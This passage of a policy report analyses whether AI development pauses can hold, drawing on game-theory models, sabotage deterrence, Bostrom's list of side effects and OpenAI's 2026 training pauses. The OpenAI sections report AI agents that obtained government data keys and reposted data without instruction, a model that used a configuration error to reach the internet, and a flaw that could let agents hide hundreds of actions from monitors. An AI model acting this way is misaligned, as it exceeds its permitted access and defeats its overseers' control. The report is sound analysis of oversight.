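Both countries can honour a pause and still become more vulnerable to cheating. In the model, they stop developing more capable AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months.

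The leader can respond only if inspectors discover the programme within that time. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. If the inspectors find the programme in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in an open race. Cheating is therefore no better than keeping the pause once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

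As the time to catch up shrinks, the countries must pay for more inspections to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, a 36-month agreement becomes too expensive to keep after about month 19.

The 2.3% risk for a 36-month pause thus assumes that both countries comply for longer than they would find worthwhile in Gan's own example. A 24-month pause would hold, because a follower that began cheating after about month 16 could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the longer pause hold too, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Equal safety research would make cooperation more valuable, moving the point at which compliance stops being worthwhile from month 19 to about month 25.

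The benefit of cheating is also unclear. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after resuming development. Cheating would help the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example by giving it a military advantage.

The payoffs also assume that governments believe a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If they believed the scenario's figure of 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume development, so its threat to resume would not be credible. An agreement could then work only between about months 6 and 10. In this model, greater danger makes a pause more valuable but also harder to enforce by threatening to race.

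### How large the leads are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the gap between open and closed models at about four months. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

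The leading American companies are even closer to one another. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October. By mid-November it ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that paused alone could lose its place within weeks. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so the gaps between unreleased models may be larger or smaller.

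A three-month lead is half as long as the one Gan assumes. It would let the leader pause for about six months instead of 12, if the follower drew the same share of its progress from diffusion.

Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down anyway, because its more important advantage is in computing power. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. It could match China's research with a fraction of that and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary AI services. Parrack adds that a lead of a few months is worth little if China can steal a model overnight, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

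But a ninefold advantage is smaller than the one in Gan's main scenario, where the follower's own research is equivalent to about 2% of the leader's computing power. At 7%, the agreement would hold until month 8, and at 18%, only until month 2.5. A ninefold advantage corresponds to 11%. This comparison is rough, because China may use its chips less efficiently and both countries' computing power is spread across many companies, but it suggests that Gan's main scenario is optimistic about how long an agreement between the United States and China could last.

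The United States could try to widen its lead. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and should not squander it. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, such as through better security, would let the leader pause alone for about 15 months and lower the risk from 29% to 18%. But a stronger leader may find it harder to get an agreement. If the leader expects to have 60% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from a deal that preserves this imbalance, and the agreement lasts only until about month 3.

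### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect countries to keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would prohibit and, without verification, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They think the threat of sabotage could restrain governments instead.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would have reason to stop it, because they would be threatened whether it succeeded or lost control of its system. The rivals could bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt training data, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Putting data centres deep underground would take years longer and cost far more, and would not protect them from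 hackers or disloyal employees.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, but that governments would have to maintain it. They recommend that countries make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. They do not want the standoff to last indefinitely, and hope fear of sabotage will persuade countries to accept verification.

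Successful sabotage reduces the danger from AI, whereas the response in Gan's model, resuming development to punish a cheat, adds to it. Sabotage could also work between equal rivals, who have no lead to protect them while they respond.

The main difficulty with sabotage is knowing when to act. A government would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded, but if it acted too early, it might attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy. But if companies improved their security to prevent theft, as Parrack recommends, their rivals would also find it harder to see that they were showing restraint.

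A cyberattack could also lead to war. A government might retaliate for an attack on its most valuable data centres, and its rival could not be sure where the retaliation would stop. Clear rules would reduce this danger but not remove it.

Deterrence may also be temporary. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who note that advances in technology can undermine it. For example, if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far less computing power, there would be many small sites to find instead of a few large ones.

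Finally, sabotage deters only projects that a rival considers threatening. Two governments that both underestimated the risk of losing control could let their companies race without threatening each other. The rapid progress of 2026 is some evidence that deterrence is not yet slowing anyone down, though it may become stronger as a government nears superintelligence.

### Evidence that a mutual slowdown can hold

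Verifying nuclear arms limits involves three tasks, according to an American assessment: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement would require all three, and governments could test them before relying on the agreement.

They could test detection by having one team hide a training run in real data centres and timing how long inspectors took to find it. In Gan's example, inspectors would remove the incentive to cheat if they could find a secret programme in an average of 31 months at the start of the pause and 15 months two years later. For a 90% chance of finding it in time, those averages would have to fall to about five months and two and a half months. At the assumed cost, the stricter standard would require more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, so the exercise should also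 measure cost.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips they might have missed and what someone could do with them. Plan A relies on inspectors to find almost all existing chips, but nobody has shown that this is possible. Governments could test the draft treaty's methods for finding chips, starting in countries that already cooperate.

The catch-up time depends on how much the follower learns from the leader, which nobody has measured either. Gan infers the 81% share from other assumptions. If leading companies kept their new methods and models to themselves for a while, researchers could see whether rivals slowed down. A large slowdown would suggest that a paused leader would have plenty of time to respond to cheating. If rivals kept up, an agreement would need much faster detection.

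Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is an early chance to test verification inside a company. Staff could break a few internal safety rules to see whether the evaluators notice without being told. The companies could publish the results and any requests for access they refused.

Countries find it harder to verify each other's compliance because inspectors might steal secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code inside a data centre and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they call the idea speculative. Before relying on such a system, each country would need to test whether the other could deceive the system or use it for spying.

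Governments should also rehearse their response, because slow decisions can cancel the benefit of detecting a violation early. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in resuming development shortens the time the agreement can hold from about 19 months to 11. If inspectors found hidden runs quickly in repeated trials and governments responded within weeks, a pause of a year or two would look practical. If the trials failed, governments would do better to agree on a shorter pause, or to also limit the growth of computing power so that a cheater would gain less by waiting.

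## Side effects of a pause, and the pauses so far

Even a pause that governments can verify may do harm. Bostrom thinks a short pause just before full deployment could make superintelligence much safer, but he also warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. The danger depends largely on who imposes the pause and what would end it.

### Three kinds of pause

A front-runner could stop alone and use its lead to take extra precautions, a government could stop the developers in its own country, or many countries could agree to prohibit development.

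| Kind of pause | How long it can last | How it is likely to fail | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front-runner uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up, at present a few months | It ends before the safety work does | It ends by itself and needs no new authority |
| A government imposes a moratorium | As long as the government keeps it in force | Work moves abroad or into the armed forces, or the ban outlasts its purpose | Developers may resume once they meet safety standards |
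| Countries agree on a prohibition | Indefinitely, if enforcement is tight | It becomes permanent, or some countries cheat | Inspectors check every country, or the agreement covers only a short, fixed period |

Bostrom finds the front-runner's pause relatively attractive because it can hardly last too long, but in a close race it may be too short to achieve much. A competitor that found the case for precautions convincing might stop too, perhaps after encouragement from its government. But as more companies reached the same level, one of them would eventually go ahead.

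A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks the reasons for it affect how easily it ends. Officials who act on a specific technical worry can lift the ban once developers have dealt with it. If a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable, lifting the ban is much harder. Governments could instead let developers proceed whenever they meet a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough. Current models can recognise when they are being tested, which supports his doubt.

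An international prohibition could cover military projects, which a national moratorium would probably exempt. But if every country obeyed it, AI development would stop everywhere, so a mistaken ban would be hard to escape. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, neither could pause alone without falling behind, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

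### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He calls them plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Five could result from a campaign even if nobody paused. The campaign could lead to useless paperwork, lose credibility when no disaster followed, draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value, turn some supporters violent, or provoke AI companies into pushing safety researchers aside.

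The other nine side effects would not all happen together. For example, a pause that moves AI work to other countries is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban, because a ban enforced strictly enough to be permanent would leave the work few places to go. The number of side effects is therefore a poor measure of the total danger.

Bostrom fears that a pause could cause a recession, and that people with less hope of a better future would fight harder over what they had. People could keep using existing AI during a pause, which would soften the economic effect, but criminals could keep using it too.

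#### Work moves to less careful developers

Suppose a careful developer could launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or pause and lower the risk to 15%. A careless rival's launch would carry a 40% risk. The pause reduces the total risk only if the rival has less than a 20% chance of launching first. If the pause lowered the careful developer's risk to 5%, it would reduce the total risk as long as that chance was below about 43%. A developer that pauses should therefore have a plan for using the time to lower its own risk.

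One reply is that rivals make much of their progress by copying the leader, so they slow down when the leader stops. Another is that training an advanced model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Both replies are more convincing for a one-year pause than for a ten-year pause, because with more time followers can develop their own methods, and better methods need fewer chips.

A national moratorium that exempted the armed forces could move the best researchers into secret military projects with less public oversight, a greater focus on destructive uses and perhaps less expertise in alignment. This version of the problem is harder to solve, because a government has little reason to end the exemption while its rivals' forces continue their work. The objection therefore counts most against a moratorium in one country.

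#### Enforcement concentrates power

Bostrom worries that the controls needed to enforce a long pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Advocates of a pause can reply that inspectors would mostly watch data centres rather than people. Scher and colleagues fear that continuing the AI race could also concentrate power.

The reply about data centres becomes weaker as better training methods make smaller groups of chips dangerous. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause holds until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control it. A ban on research, like the one in the draft treaty, would slow the improvement in training methods, but inspectors would have to monitor people as well as machines. A pause of two or three years requires much less monitoring than an indefinite one.

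#### A temporary stop becomes permanent

Bostrom compares repeatedly postponing a launch to deciding to get into cold water but continually putting it off. The people in charge could also change, and if each new group were fairly young and healthy, it would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the launch date.

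Some past moratoriums have been lifted, and others have stayed in place. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in California the next year. In 2014, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a new review procedure. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling and planned to reconsider it by 1990, but the moratorium is still in force.

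In both research cases, scientists wanted to continue and the authorities found acceptable rules. The whaling ban lasted partly because many member countries came to oppose whaling itself. That fits Bostrom's concern about a movement that stigmatises superintelligence, although three cases can't show how often temporary bans become permanent.

An expiry date would help keep a pause from becoming permanent, because the pause would end unless governments voted to renew it. People who fear permanent stagnation will prefer a pause that lapses by default. But such a pause could also end before anyone had solved alignment, so people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer one that continues unless governments vote to end it.

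### Overhang

Suppose the largest training run today uses one unit of computing power, and the amount available triples each year. Without a pause, the largest run would use three units after one year and nine after two. Now suppose governments cap training runs at one unit for two years, but factories keep making chips. When the cap lifts, a developer can go straight from one unit to nine.

Nine times the computing power does not make a model nine times as capable, but people still lose the chance to learn from the three-unit model in between. The nine-unit model arrives about when it would have without the cap, so in this simple case safety researchers gain no extra time to prepare for it and have less experience with similar systems.

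Better training methods can add to the jump at the end of a pause. At the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If developers can use new methods in the training runs they are still allowed, their models improve gradually during the pause and the final jump remains ninefold. If governments ban all training but let research on methods continue, gains in both methods and computing power build up unused, and the jump is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in computing power.

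The most direct remedy is to limit chips as well as training. If the stock of chips stops growing, no extra computing power builds up. Such a limit is harder to agree on, because people also use chips to run existing models, and chipmakers would lose a great deal of money.

Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If they let the largest training run grow ninefold a year after the pause, while available computing power kept tripling, developers would need two more years to catch up. People could study the intermediate models, but inspectors would have to keep enforcing a limit while developers had more and more spare chips they could use to break it.

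A pause might also shrink the overhang by making chips less profitable. If the available computing power doubled each year instead of tripling, the jump after two years would be fourfold instead of ninefold. But demand for existing AI could keep investment high. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power would probably still buy chips even if it could not train larger models.

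These replies show how governments could reduce overhang, but there is little direct evidence of how large the overhang would be. If computing power triples each year, it grows by only about 4% in two weeks, so the pauses of 2026 were far too short to test the idea.

### The letter that produced no pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter did not lead to a pause, although thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk, who started his own AI company the same year.

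Bostrom worries that people who pause too early may find it pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He also worries that warnings nobody heeds can lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. The letter is a partial test of the second worry, because AI companies continued to train larger models and six months passed without a catastrophe.

The 2023 letter calling for a pause was unsuccessful, but it did not make the idea unacceptable. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, though they did so after a series of security incidents, so this is not evidence that the letter persuaded them. Bostrom also notes that an unsuccessful call for a pause can do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like a moderate alternative. Since no pause took place in 2023, the episode is not evidence of how people would react to a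 pause that turned out to be useless.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause was much smaller than stopping a training run. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI suspended access to a model that some staff had been using, which was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and the company used what it learned to build new ones.

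OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and to early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might meet the company's threshold for critical danger in cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models it intended to release.

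Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It isolated risky programs from the internet and from one another, moved safety research to the more secure systems first, and began monitoring far more of its models' activity. If staff could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity.

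OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, and said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the burden of a pause can therefore continue after training resumes.

#### The September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

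OpenAI later gave a different cause for the pause, although the timing had suggested these incidents. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause began on 20 September, five days before the announcement, and ended on 1 October. It covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

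During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. The exercise also improved security outside OpenAI, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' computers.

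Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also wants developers to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says these documents should ideally be as thorough as those in aviation or nuclear power, but that this is difficult because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

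Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a trial review they had carried out earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

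On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company could delay that release without stopping work on other models.

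#### What the rivals did

In August, Anthropic was also slowing some releases and offering models to selected partners first, but Axios reported that neither it nor OpenAI was stopping. The leading companies had signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that they might not agree.

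Neither Condon nor Reuters mentions a rival that stopped training during OpenAI's September pause. The White House accord signed that month did not require any company to stop.

OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind its competitors because of the pause. A Google model led the Artificial Analysis ranking four weeks after OpenAI resumed training, but only briefly. Google had probably done most of the work on that model before the pause, so its success is weak evidence of what happens when a competitor stops.

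### Calls for a halt at the end of 2026

The leading companies now talk openly about limits, but they are not asking for a halt to all advanced development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

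A perplexity limit would account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power does not. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 occurred during long tasks. Regulators would therefore need other measures too.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for eventually limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They did not argue for stopping now, and called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

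Other groups want much more. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. MIRI still wants a worldwide halt.

The American government still opposes a pause. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. A voluntary pause by American companies is therefore much more likely in the near future than a national moratorium or a treaty.

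### From days to years

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important training, find weaknesses and start again. That is some evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. The work done during the pauses had a fairly clear end, because engineers can close a route to the internet and test whether an agent still gets out. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, so a pause meant to solve that problem could last much longer and be harder to end.

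OpenAI also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. It announced the August pause only after those two weeks ended, and nobody had to force it to comply. An enforced pause would have to bind companies that thought the danger was exaggerated, and they would have more reason to hide work or look for exemptions. OpenAI's experience is no evidence of how well inspectors could detect such evasion.

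OpenAI's pauses also did not test the most serious side effects. A two-week pause gives rivals little time to overtake, and a company that wants to resume is unlikely to let a pause become permanent. OpenAI expects to pause again, and the next pause would provide more evidence if the company let outside evaluators watch from the beginning. A three-month pause by two competitors would provide even more. Computing power would grow by about a third in that time if it kept tripling each year, and evaluators could see whether the companies bought fewer chips, moved researchers to exempt projects or raised the limits gradually when they resumed.
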